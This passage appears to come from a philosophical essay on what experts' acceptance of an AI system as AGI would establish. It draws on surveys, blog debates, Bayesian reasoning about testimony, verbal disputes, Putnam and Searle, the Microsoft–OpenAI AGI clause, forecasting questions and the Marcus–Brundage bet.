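We could at least learn what experts believe from a good survey. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, ran the best-known survey of philosophers in late 2020. Its *Survey Results* cover 1,785 respondents, of whom 1,092 answered a question about which groups have at least some conscious members. Only 3 per cent, or about 37 people, accepted or leaned towards the view that some AI systems of the time were conscious. For future AI systems the figure was 39 per cent, with 27 per cent against. By comparison, it was 35 per cent for flies and 65 per cent for fish.

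These figures are about consciousness, not intelligence, so we can't infer from them how many philosophers would accept that an AGI exists. The survey also took place two years before ChatGPT came out.

Another question in the survey was about Searle's Chinese room. Of those who answered, 67 per cent thought the room doesn't understand and 18 per cent thought it does. That result is closer to the present dispute, because some critics of the Comment say LLMs lack understanding. But a philosopher who agrees with the 67 per cent can, like Searle, still accept an AGI under a definition based on performance.

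Surveys of AI researchers have asked other questions. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, reported that 76 per cent of the people it surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This was a forecast about one method, so a respondent could have expected AGI to arrive soon by another route. Someone who doubted scaling in 2025 might also accept a system that exists in 2026 as AGI.

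Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked researchers whether "current LLM-based systems are intelligent". They received 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025, mostly from academics in Europe and North America. Of these respondents, 29 per cent agreed, and 40 per cent expected to agree about future systems based on similar technology. More than 80 per cent considered generalisation, adaptability and reasoning relevant to intelligence, and for each of the three, more than half said that LLMs lacked it.

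This question is still about intelligence in general, not human-level intelligence. When Højer and colleagues asked which things on a list were intelligent, more people chose ants than LLMs, and more chose LLMs than amoebas. Nobody who calls an ant intelligent means that it is as capable as a person. If everyone who accepts a system as an AGI would also call it intelligent, then at most 29 per cent of these researchers, and probably fewer, would have accepted the LLMs of that time as AGI. We can infer little from this about Astra, which came out more than a year and a half later.

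The differences between groups show how hard it is to decide whose opinion should count. About 56 per cent of students called LLMs intelligent, compared with about 23 per cent of senior researchers. Senior researchers have more experience, but they may also be more attached to older ideas about how intelligence has to work. People whose goal was to build intelligent technology were more likely to say that LLMs were already intelligent. We can't tell from the survey whether their goal biased them or whether they chose it because they already believed such technology was within reach.

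### The replies to the Comment

None of these surveys asked philosophers whether an AGI already exists. The two blog discussions from February 2026 address this question more directly, because the participants were responding to a claim that one does. Daily Nous has 24 comments and Leiter Reports has 51 responses, some from people who don't work in philosophy.

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher who has written about the minds of AI systems, was the first to reply on Leiter Reports. In his opinion, LLMs had had human-level intelligence "for more than two years". The next reply was "No, of course not. For god’s sake." Leiter then announced that he would publish only comments with arguments. The discussion can't serve as a vote, because after that nobody could add a plain yes or no.

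Many of the replies were also hasty. On Daily Nous, Patrick Lin and Daniel Story indicated that they had read the Comment quickly, and the commenter Andrew had no access to it. Will Conner and others repeatedly said that they weren't experts. Several of their arguments are good, but few of their verdicts are considered enough to count as acceptance or rejection. Even Kirk-Giannini's single sentence is hard to classify, although his published work suggests that he had thought about the subject before he wrote it.

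Most of the named philosophers on Daily Nous who gave an opinion of the Comment criticised it, though Martin Peterson wrote that he was sympathetic to its conclusion. Elisa Freschi called it "self-aggrandising" and surprisingly unelaborated for something that two philosophers had helped to write. We can't infer from these replies that most philosophers reject the Comment, because people chose whether to reply, and those who found it reasonable were probably less likely to bother. People who criticised its arguments also didn't necessarily reject its conclusion. Conner said explicitly that he wasn't denying that LLMs are generally intelligent.

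Several participants rejected the question. One commenter on Leiter Reports compared "human intelligence" to Wittgenstein's example of "game", a word we use without trouble but can't define, and found the arguments that LLMs are *not* intelligent very unconvincing. Another asked what "it" refers to when we ask whether an LLM is intelligent. This commenter argued that nothing in nature separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one user's conversation from another's, as bodies separate one dog from another, and that the companies selling the models drew those lines. That doesn't seem to refute the Comment, because people also draw the lines between companies, and we can still ask which company is better at making cars.

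Kenny Easwaran and Cameron Buckner took a position between accepting and denying the Comment's claim. Easwaran thinks that people are clearly more general than thermostats or calculators, but that the intelligence of some animals, corporations and neural networks is too different from ours for us to say which is more general. Buckner agrees that we will probably share the world with agents that exceed our generality in some ways and fall well short of it in others. Both know the technical work well enough to discuss it in detail.

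## What a philosopher's acceptance would establish

If Easwaran or Buckner announced that Astra is an AGI, the announcement might do three things. It might be evidence that Astra has general intelligence. It might help settle what the term "AGI" covers. And if two companies had signed a contract under which AGI arrives when Buckner says so, his announcement would make it true under that contract that AGI had arrived.

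### Acceptance as evidence

Suppose everyone has agreed on a criterion and a careful philosopher is about to study a new system. She has a 60 per cent chance of accepting it as an AGI if it meets the criterion, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Her acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1, or 6. A reader who had given the system a 20 per cent chance of being an AGI (odds of 1 to 4) would move to odds of 6 to 4, or 60 per cent. If she did not accept it, the ratio would be 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and the reader's estimate would drop to 10 per cent.

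Other philosophers would be more or less likely to accept. These figures are invented, but they show why the same announcement is stronger evidence from some people than from others.

| Philosopher | Accepts if it is an AGI | Accepts if it isn't | Ratio if they accept | Ratio if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful philosopher | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 |
| Enthusiast | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
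| Movable sceptic | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Immovable sceptic | 0% | 0% | none | 1 |

The enthusiast's acceptance would raise the reader's estimate only from 20 to 28 per cent, but a refusal would lower it to 3 per cent. Ben Goertzel spent decades hoping for AGI, so his claim that Astra lacks a creative spark deserves some weight. But he also runs his own AGI project, so he may have a motive to find fault with a rival's model.

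The movable sceptic's refusal changes little, because this person usually refuses even when the system qualifies. Acceptance would raise the reader's probability that the system qualifies from 20 to 83 per cent. This increase depends heavily on the 1 per cent chance of accepting wrongly, which is hard to estimate. If the true chance were 5 per cent, the likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to 4. A sceptic who accepts may also have changed their mind about what the term means rather than about the machine, so it matters what persuaded them.

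If no evidence could change a sceptic's mind, the sceptic's refusal leaves the reader's estimate at 20 per cent. Feser comes close to this case, because he holds that more data and better algorithms can only make a simulation more convincing. His argument may still be good, and a reader who finds it convincing has a reason to deny that Astra is intelligent. But Feser's refusal after seeing another model adds nothing to that argument.

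A philosopher's past statements give only a rough idea of the real probabilities. Kirk-Giannini had already said on Leiter Reports that much weaker LLMs had human-level intelligence, so his acceptance of Astra would be predictable and would tell us little about what newer models can do. Tim Maudlin said on Daily Nous that good output alone could never persuade him, so his refusal after another record score would tell us almost nothing. But he does think it matters whether a system works in something like the way we do, so if he accepted a model after studying research on its inner workings, that would be much better evidence.

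Most philosophers have said nothing in public about Astra, probably because they haven't studied it or have other work to do, and they would have said nothing whether or not it was an AGI. Their silence is therefore different from a refusal to accept it as one.

### One acceptance among many

A headline that a philosopher has accepted an AGI may only show that somebody went looking for one. Take the 1,785 respondents to the PhilPapers survey, and suppose that each would have an independent 1 per cent chance of accepting a system that isn't an AGI. We should then expect about 18 mistaken acceptances. The chance of at least one is

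1 − 0.99¹⁷⁸⁵ ≈ 0.99999998

If the system *is* an AGI, the chance that at least one philosopher accepts it can't be higher than 1, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. Even if each philosopher had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a system that isn't an AGI, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one did, and the ratio couldn't exceed about 1.2.

How much a philosopher's acceptance establishes depends on how the person quoting them found them. If a journalist chose three careful philosophers in advance and two of them accepted, the ratio would be 6 × 6 × 0.44, or about 16. If she kept calling philosophers until two had accepted and left out the refusals, her readers would learn almost nothing, since she would eventually have found two whether or not the system was AGI.

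Chen and colleagues wrote the *Nature* Comment together, so their four signatures don't give the ratio of 6⁴, or 1,296, that four careful philosophers would give if they accepted independently. Anyone who rejected the article's conclusion would presumably not have signed it, so we could have predicted that all four would agree. Zach Barnett argues in *Philosophical Studies* that when we can predict with certainty that several thinkers will agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of their beliefs would be alone.

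Suppose, for illustration, that one author reached the conclusion first, with a ratio of 6. After long discussion, each of the other three had a 90 per cent chance of joining if the conclusion was right and a 70 per cent chance if it was wrong. The ratio for all four is then

6 × (0.9/0.7)³ ≈ 13

This is about twice what one acceptance would give, and a hundredth of 1,296. The figure may be a little too low, because people from different fields can catch one another's mistakes, so a conclusion that survived their discussion may be more reliable than one that any of them reached alone. But their joint verdict would still be one piece of evidence, though a better one, rather than four.

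Agreement can be strong evidence even if it was nearly certain, though not if it was certain. Two independent judges who are each right 99 per cent of the time will agree about 98 per cent of the time, yet the second judge's agreement still multiplies the odds that the first is right by 99. So we need to ask not only whether we expected two people to agree, but also whether the second would have agreed if the first had been wrong. A convert from Maudlin's side would be valuable partly because we wouldn't expect him to repeat Chen's mistakes.

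### When philosophers split

Philosophers have written a lot about what to do when equally good judges disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such people epistemic peers, meaning they are equally well placed to answer the question. In the best-known example, from David Christensen, five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly and add a 20 per cent tip. One works out in his head that each owes $43, while another gets $45. The two have been equally reliable in the past, and neither seems especially sharp or tired tonight. Christensen thinks the first friend should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

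This is the "conciliatory" answer. Its strongest form, the Equal Weight View, combines three claims. A peer's disagreement gives you a reason to think you are mistaken. That reason is as strong as the one your own opinion gives you to think you are right. And you can't dismiss your peer's opinion merely because it differs from yours, though you could if you knew your friend had drunk too much wine.

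If Chen were 70 per cent confident that current LLMs are generally intelligent and Maudlin were 30 per cent confident, then under the Equal Weight View they should both move to 50 per cent. Neither would have to believe that an LLM is half intelligent, just as nobody at the restaurant should conclude that each person owes $44. The third claim also rules out a common argument in this debate, in which an enthusiast calls a sceptic biased just because the sceptic denies that AGI exists. The enthusiast would need separate evidence, for example that the sceptic hasn't tried a model since 2023.

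"Steadfast" philosophers hold that you may sometimes keep your opinion when others disagree. Peter van Inwagen argues that you may have an insight that you can't fully communicate. Someone who has worked with Astra every day for months might well have a sense of its abilities that they can't put into words. But the sceptic may have an equally strong sense of its failures. Richard Feldman imagines two people at a window, one of whom seems to see the dean standing on the lawn while the other sees nobody. Neither can share their experience with the other, but Feldman argues that both should become less sure. That seems right, unless one of them has a separate reason to trust their own eyes more.

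Thomas Kelly's argument for the steadfast side is more useful to a reader of the AGI debate. He argues that a person's belief is the result of their evidence, so anyone who counts both the evidence and the belief counts the evidence twice. If you have already weighed the olympiad medals and the other results that Chen and colleagues rely on, their verdict isn't one more result to add to them. But Kelly grants that a competent person's belief is evidence about how good their evidence is. A reader who can't tell how much weight an olympiad medal deserves can still learn something from Chen and colleagues' judgment of it, while a specialist in testing LLMs will learn less.

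Most readers aren't the peers of either Chen or Maudlin, and can't tell which of them is better placed to judge. The encyclopedia compares this to not knowing which of two people is heavier. Their weights almost certainly differ, but for practical purposes you have to treat them as equal. Even so, a reader shouldn't simply let the two opinions cancel out. If both philosophers resemble the careful philosopher in the table and judge independently, one acceptance and one refusal give a ratio of 6 × 0.44, or about 2.7, which would raise a 20 per cent probability to 40 per cent. Careful philosophers often refuse even when a system qualifies, so it takes about two refusals to offset one acceptance.

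All this advice assumes that the people who disagree are answering the same question. The friends at the restaurant mean the same thing by "what each of us owes", but it is much less clear that two philosophers mean the same thing by "intelligence".

### Dropping the word

William James described a group of people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and as the man walks around the tree, the squirrel moves too, so that the trunk always stays between them. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel move. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being first to the north of it, then to the east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

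David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. To test for this, he proposes banning the word and looking for a sentence that the two sides still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Two people arguing about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used a knife on his former wife. If two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet stop using "planet", they may find nothing left to argue about.

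This test suits the dispute between Feser and Chen and colleagues because both sides say what they mean by intelligence. The test has to ban "AGI", "intelligent" and related words such as "cognitive", or the dispute will continue in those words.

| Question | Chen and colleagues | Feser | Do they still disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can LLMs hold conversations and solve hard problems? | Yes | He doesn't deny it, but says they can often be tripped up | Only about how well |
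| Do LLMs grasp what their words mean? | Apparently yes, since they infer understanding from behaviour | No | Yes |
| Could a computer's behaviour be good evidence that it grasps meanings? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Could running the right program be enough for grasping meanings? | They seem committed to yes | No | Yes |

Chalmers also suggests replacing the disputed word with two new ones. Here, "intelligence₁" could mean broad, strong abilities like those people have, and "intelligence₂" could mean the capacity for abstract thought and reasoning, which is how Feser defines intelligence. Feser could grant that LLMs have something close to intelligence₁, because he says that abilities in mathematics, language and science normally follow from intelligence but don't constitute it. The two sides would still disagree about intelligence₂.

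Their dispute is therefore partly verbal, as Magnus's *Turing cycles* would lead us to expect. But they also disagree in substance about whether a machine can grasp meanings. Chen and colleagues would treat Astra's results as relevant to that question, and Feser wouldn't.

The dispute between Chen and Maudlin seems to be more verbal than this. If they avoided the word "intelligent", they could agree that LLMs produce generally good answers and do so rather differently from people. Maudlin, unlike Chen and colleagues, thinks this difference counts against calling LLMs intelligent. They might still disagree about how large the difference is, or whether it makes good answers on one task a poor guide to performance on the next, but researchers can investigate both questions. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal has a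 heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually choose their words with care. That is a good reason to list the remaining disagreements before dismissing a dispute, though it applies less to blog remarks, which are usually worded less carefully than books.

Chalmers points out that agreement can be verbal too. Forrester accepts Astra as AGI under a definition that a system can begin to meet within one domain, while Chen and colleagues require breadth across many. If both say AGI is here, they have accepted different claims, so nobody should multiply their likelihood ratios as if they supported the same one. A list of experts who say AGI has arrived is therefore less useful unless it also gives their definitions.

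A philosopher who accepts Astra as AGI can offer reasons for drawing the term's boundary in a certain place, but can't settle how we should use the word. For example, the philosopher could argue that it would be arbitrary to exclude a machine that does everything our clear examples do. Other people would be free to adopt the proposal or ignore it. By contrast, when the International Astronomical Union voted in 2006 for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, most textbooks followed. Astronomers had given the Union the job of naming things, but no body has similar authority over "AGI", and philosophers certainly don't.

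### A decision or a discovery

In *Robots*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964) argued that some questions about machines can't be settled by finding out more about them. He imagined robots that speak English, build scientific theories and at first know nothing about their own construction. When a robot says that something looks red, it is in an internal state that Putnam calls having "flip-flop 72" on. The robot can report how things look without having heard of flip-flops, just as an ancient Greek could report a pain without knowing about nerves. Robot philosophers might later argue about whether seeming to see red just *is* having flip-flop 72 on, using the same arguments that human philosophers use about brains.

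Putnam then asks whether a robot called Oscar is conscious. Oscar obeys the same psychological laws as a human being, so his beliefs, wishes and moods affect one another and his behaviour as ours do, though the parts that realise them are different. Putnam finds the usual arguments on both sides bad. Some people say that a robot is like a gramophone record, so that when we laugh at its joke we are enjoying the programmer's wit. A commenter on Leiter Reports takes a similar view of LLMs, crediting the intelligence to the people whose work the software aggregates. Putnam replies to the gramophone argument that a robot might start out as helpless as a baby and learn our culture by growing up among us. Its programmer would then have invented a system that can make new jokes, but not the jokes it makes.

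Putnam also criticises materialists, who say that consciousness is a property of matter organised in a certain way. He sees nothing in the meaning of the word "conscious" that forces us to apply it to Oscar. So neither the facts nor the rules of English seem to settle whether Oscar is conscious.

Putnam holds that the question of whether the robot Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat robots like Oscar as fellow members of our linguistic community, and until we do, it is neither true nor false that they are conscious. Someone might object that there is an answer but we can never know it. Putnam responds by supposing that these robots build robots of their own, which they regard as mere machines. A robot philosopher might claim that the new machines either have sensations or lack them, and that no robot can ever find out which.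 Putnam thinks that we, looking on, would see no reason to believe in this hidden fact, because the robot philosopher already knows how the machines are built and what psychological laws they obey. He thinks we are in the same position with Oscar. Putnam himself would prefer to include robots like Oscar in our community. He thinks that excluding a robot for having hard parts instead of soft ones would be as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

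The comparison with the second set of robots is the weakest step. It persuades us only if we look at the first robots from outside and assume that they have no hidden sensations. If they do have sensations, a robot philosopher who wonders whether its own machines have them too is asking a good question, even if it can't find the answer. Someone who believes there is a fact about whether Oscar feels pain will say that our decision can't change it. Putnam's commentator at the 1964 symposium had a different objection and thought him "too ready to give robots the vote". He doubted that human psychology consists of laws that a robot could share, though he admitted that we might helplessly accept such a robot if we met one.

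Berk (2022), in *Putnam's Problem of the Robot and Extended Minds*, rejects Putnam's preferred decision. He argues that extending consciousness to robots would make the category unintelligible, and that we should see robots as products of an extended human consciousness. This view seems natural for a notebook or a calculator, but it fits much less well with a robot that learns to make jokes nobody had thought of.

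Even if Putnam is right about consciousness, his argument doesn't carry over directly to intelligence. His question about Oscar arises after we know everything about the robot's psychology, which, as he describes it, includes the ability to reason, learn and build theories. By then we would already know whether Oscar is intelligent in any sense based on performance. We might still have to decide whether a machine is intelligent in Feser's sense, because Feser's question about meaning, like the question about consciousness, seems to remain open after we know everything the machine can do.

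Actual LLMs are also nothing like Oscar. GPT-5's uneven abilities don't fit the psychological laws that describe people. Here we may need a decision for a more ordinary reason. The phrase "human-level intelligence" was clear enough when the only candidates were people and simple machines like calculators. Nobody had to say how much memory counted, because in people it nearly always came with the other abilities. Once we decide how much it counts, we can again discover whether a given model qualifies.

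Some reasons for such a decision are better than others. One commenter on Leiter Reports says that people ask about human intelligence partly because they need to know whether LLMs deserve moral consideration. The commenter predicts that society will decide they don't, because deciding otherwise would be inconvenient and LLMs won't make trouble on their own behalf, and concludes that LLMs aren't humanly intelligent. The prediction may be right, but inconvenience is no reason to think that a system lacks an ability. Putnam at least supports his preference with a reason that would apply to any machine of the same kind.

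### Facts that acceptance creates

In some areas, acceptance does make things true. John Searle, who devised the Chinese room, explained how in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), using the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A printed piece of paper counts as a five-pound note in Britain, and a few words spoken in front of a registrar count as getting married. The paper is money because people accept a rule that notes from a certain issuer are money, not because of its chemistry. Their acceptance lets whoever holds the note pay with it. A fact that holds because the right people accept it is a status fact.

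People can still be wrong about a particular case. A shopkeeper may take a forged note, and everyone who handles it afterwards may believe it is real, but it isn't money under the rule because the right issuer didn't print it. So even status facts depend both on people accepting the rule and on each case meeting the rule's requirements. Some rules require only a declaration, as when a chair who has the power to close a meeting does so by saying that it is closed.

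Being intelligent isn't a status fact, which an authority can make true by declaring it. Being a chess grandmaster is a status fact, because you become one when the international chess federation awards you the title under its rules. But the federation can't make you play well. An elderly grandmaster keeps the title after her play has declined, and a teenager may play at grandmaster level for a year before getting it. The title is still evidence of skill, because the federation awards it mainly for results against strong opponents.

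We can use the same distinction to answer part of a comment on Leiter Reports that compares the lines between one LLM and another to the conventions that turn strips of green paper into dollar bills. The commenter suggests that if AI is intelligent, we are only making it so "as if by fiat". Convention may well decide whether GPT-4 and GPT-5 count as one system or two, but what a system can do stays the same whether or not people call it intelligent. A pocket calculator still couldn't write a letter if everyone agreed that it had general intelligence.

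When a word changes meaning, it can be harder to see that the things it describes have not changed. If English speakers start using "intelligent" for anything that answers questions well, the sentence "LLMs are intelligent" will become true under the new meaning. But the change will not give any LLM a new ability or create any new obligations.

"Being an AGI under this contract" can be a status fact. Two companies could agree, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, that certain rights depend on a declaration that AGI has been reached. Suppose their contract says that AGI exists when three of five named philosophers declare that it does. Once the third declares it, AGI exists under the contract, even if all three are mistaken about the machine and their mistake costs one company billions.

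The contract's wording determines what the philosophers' acceptance establishes. If the contract defines AGI as whatever they accept as AGI, their decision settles the question under the contract, just as a football referee's decision that a goal stands settles the score even if a replay shows that the ball never crossed the line. If the contract instead defines AGI by what a system can do and asks the philosophers to report whether a model can do it, their report is evidence, like a doctor's certificate that a patient is fit to travel, and one side could in principle show that it was wrong.

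This is also why a dispute about the word "AGI" can be verbal and still matter. Chalmers cites a Monty Python sketch in which a man pays for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. What counts as an argument may be a question about a word, but the answer determines whether the man got what he paid for.

### What doesn't follow from acceptance

The claim a philosopher makes by accepting Astra as an AGI depends on her criterion. Autonomy is the clearest example. Chen and colleagues don't require it, so their acceptance of LLMs as AGI doesn't imply that LLMs have goals of their own. OpenAI's charter does require it, so someone who accepted Astra under the charter would be claiming that it can work with little supervision, though not necessarily that it chooses its own ultimate goals.

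Meeting a criterion based on performance doesn't show that a machine is conscious. Putnam, who was more willing than most to call robots conscious, insisted that a machine can have a psychology without being conscious. His example was the mechanical mice built by the engineer Claude Shannon, which learned in the way that one theory of conditioning describes. Asking a model whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the question either. A commenter on Leiter Reports points out that developers have trained LLMs to say that they aren't conscious. They would presumably say so whether or not they were conscious, so their denial is almost no evidence.

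Whether a system has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake, is another question. A newborn baby can't do any of the tasks Chen and colleagues list, and nobody thinks we may therefore hurt it. This suggests that moral status doesn't require general intelligence. Whether intelligence without feelings could be enough is more controversial. Some philosophers would say that a being with goals can have interests even if it feels nothing, while others would say that nothing can go well or badly for a being without feelings. Accepting Astra as an AGI doesn't commit anyone to either view.

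Safety depends on what a system can do, what it tends to do, what it has access to and who is using it. A program that can only find weaknesses in banking software could do enormous damage even though it isn't general. A much more general system might do little harm if it could only answer questions from a few supervised testers. Greater ability does make some accidents and some kinds of misuse worse, so philosophers' acceptance of a system as AGI can be a reason to run more safety tests, but it doesn't show how those tests will turn out.

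The economic effect of an AGI would depend on its price, its reliability and whether the law allows people to use it. A hospital may need a human doctor's signature however good the machine's diagnosis is. An AGI that cost £300 an hour to run would replace few people who earn £30 an hour. Software that only translates, by comparison, can put many translators out of work.

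## Using expert acceptance as a milestone

A contract or a forecast needs an event that people can date. Nobody can date the moment a machine becomes generally intelligent, but a statement by experts is much easier to date. Lawyers and forecasters have therefore used expert acceptance as a stand-in for AGI, and Turing did something similar in 1950.

### Turing's forecast

Besides his forecast about five-minute conversations, Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

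In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport thinks only half of this forecast has come true. The use of words has changed, in his view, because ordinary people now talk to LLMs every day and ask them for advice. But he thinks general educated opinion hasn't changed, because experts still don't generally accept that any system has passed the Turing test.

The way people talk about machines and thinking has changed. Rapaport cites a 1958 dictionary that described machines as unintelligent by definition, and Wittgenstein's 1934 remark that "a machine thinks" seems nonsensical, as if one had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. Few people today would call a thinking machine a contradiction in terms, even if they are sure none exists.

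Taken literally, though, the forecast failed. Anyone who said in 2000 that machines think could expect disagreement, and that is still true, as Chen and colleagues found when they published their Comment. A weaker version of the forecast, that people can talk of machines thinking without sounding confused, has come true. But it was arguably true by 1997, when people watching Deep Blue play Kasparov could say that the computer was thinking about its move.

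Ordinary speech is a troublesome milestone because people can change how they use words even if machines don't improve much. Rapaport notes that a word for one kind of thing often grows to cover a wider kind. In 1936 Turing used "computer" only for people who did calculations, but by 1950 he was distinguishing "human computers" from digital ones. We may also stop caring whether a label is accurate, as with "smartphone", which nobody takes as evidence that a phone is smart. If people would have started to say that machines think even without much better machines, the change in their speech is weak evidence about the machines. One way to test whether the word has changed is to ask the same speakers about a computer from 1990. If they now say that it could think too, the word has changed. If they don't, they are probably responding to something new in the machines.

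The milestone also depends on whose opinion counts as educated. Rapaport compares the Turing test to a cooking contest, where a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that the other judges love. He calls people who take an LLM's output at face value "credulous" judges and experts who look for its failures "incredulous" ones, and finds that only the credulous public has clearly accepted LLMs as intelligent. He concludes that intelligence is in the eye of the judge. This goes too far when there is an agreed criterion, because judges with different tastes can still agree on how many problems a system has solved. Without such a criterion, somebody can bring the milestone forward or put it off by changing the judges.

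### The clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft and OpenAI had billions of dollars at stake in a milestone of this kind. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). That year's contract, made public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. A lawyer told VentureBeat (*OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI*) that leaving such a decision to a board would often be unusual, although OpenAI meant most of the board's members to have no equity in the company.

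A later agreement reportedly added the condition about $100 billion in profits. As reported, it concerned what OpenAI's systems were *able* to earn, so checking it still requires judgement, even if it sounds easier to check than the charter's definition. It also tied AGI to the state of OpenAI's business. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that the company was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

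In October 2025 the two companies changed the process. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would then verify the declaration. A good deal depended on the result:

| Term | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Continues | Ends, with payments spread over a longer period |
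| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Continue until 2030 at the latest | End |
| Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers | Continues | Ends |
| Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products | Continue until 2032 | Continue until 2032, and cover models made after AGI |

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, or $2 billion on every $10 billion. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict, and Microsoft from a late one. Field (2025) wrote in *OpenAI has an AGI problem* that OpenAI came out of the deal under "an entirely new level of pressure" to achieve AGI.

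The panel was a sensible way to stop either company from judging its own case, but it could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI had chosen not to, perhaps to avoid regulators' attention, the panel would have had nothing to verify, however capable the models were. Outsiders could not have inferred from the panel's silence whether AGI existed.

Outsiders couldn't have assessed a verdict either. The Decoder complained in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* that the companies had published no clear definition, no criteria and no names. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* reported that they also hadn't disclosed how they would select the panel's members. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, again without describing either. The 2019 definition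 is now public, though it isn't clear whether it still applied after the later agreements. Neither chief executive seemed to think much of the concept. According to The Decoder, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the October deal, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed self-awarded AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

The clause seems to have ended on 27 April 2026. That day, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but loses exclusivity. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison read it as ending the clause, while *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* more cautiously called the new wording "an apparent reference"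 to the clause. Aguilera Briones warns that the companies haven't given their reasons or said whether the panel still has a role, so we can't infer that they found the clause unworkable. Still, both companies can check a date and a sum of money, so they no longer have to agree on what AGI is to know when the payments stop.

No verdict by the panel ever became public, so the case doesn't show how well experts would have done the job. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made his remarks about AGI only four months after the change. If the clause had still been in force, Microsoft and OpenAI might have had to argue about whether those remarks counted as a declaration.

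### Forecasting what experts will say

Forecasters also need something they can check. They can, for example, ask when most members of a chosen panel of experts will agree that AGI exists. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 per cent chance of this happening before 2100 and thinks that, if it does, it is as likely to happen by 2050 as later. The forecaster then puts the chance of agreement by 2050 at 30 per cent (0.6 × 0.5).

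Someone could make such a forecast without rejecting the claims made in 2026. If the question set a much higher standard than Chen and colleagues do, such as beating specialists in every field, a respondent could accept their conclusion about today's LLMs and still answer 2050.

Forecasts of this kind also depend on when a system meets the definition and how long most of the panel takes to agree that it has. If a system qualified in 2040 and the panel took five years to agree, the correct forecast would be 2045. Two forecasters can therefore expect the same machines at the same time but give different years because one thinks experts are slower to change their minds.

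Some questions on the forecasting site Metaculus are purely about opinion. Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, asked forecasters to predict a result of the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, on the consciousness of future AI systems. The 59 forecasters' combined prediction was 52.7, and the result was 39.19, which matches the survey's 39 per cent. The question is well made in one respect, because a published survey settles it and nobody has to decide whether any machine is conscious. But the forecasters missed by more than 13 points, even though the survey took place within a year of the question opening. If philosophers' opinions are that hard to predict a year ahead, we shouldn't expect much from predictions about 2050.

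Metaculus also asks whether David Chalmers, the philosopher whose test for verbal disputes separates Chen from Feser, will believe before 2030 that there is conscious AI. In October 2025 the forecast was 57 per cent. That isn't a 57 per cent chance that conscious AI will exist. Suppose you think Chalmers would believe in it 80 per cent of the time if it existed and 30 per cent of the time if it didn't. A forecast of 57 per cent then implies a 54 per cent chance that it will exist, because

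0.8 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.46 = 0.57

If you think Chalmers is easier to persuade, and put the figures at 95 and 50 per cent, the same forecast implies a chance of only about 16 per cent. A reader therefore needs a view about how easily he is persuaded, as well as the forecast, to learn anything about machines from a question like this.

### Ten tasks instead of opinions

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet meant to avoid relying on expert opinion about AGI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and both men agree that doing eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

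They would expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and learning a new video game within hours. Two others, writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, need an expert's skill. The remaining four are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

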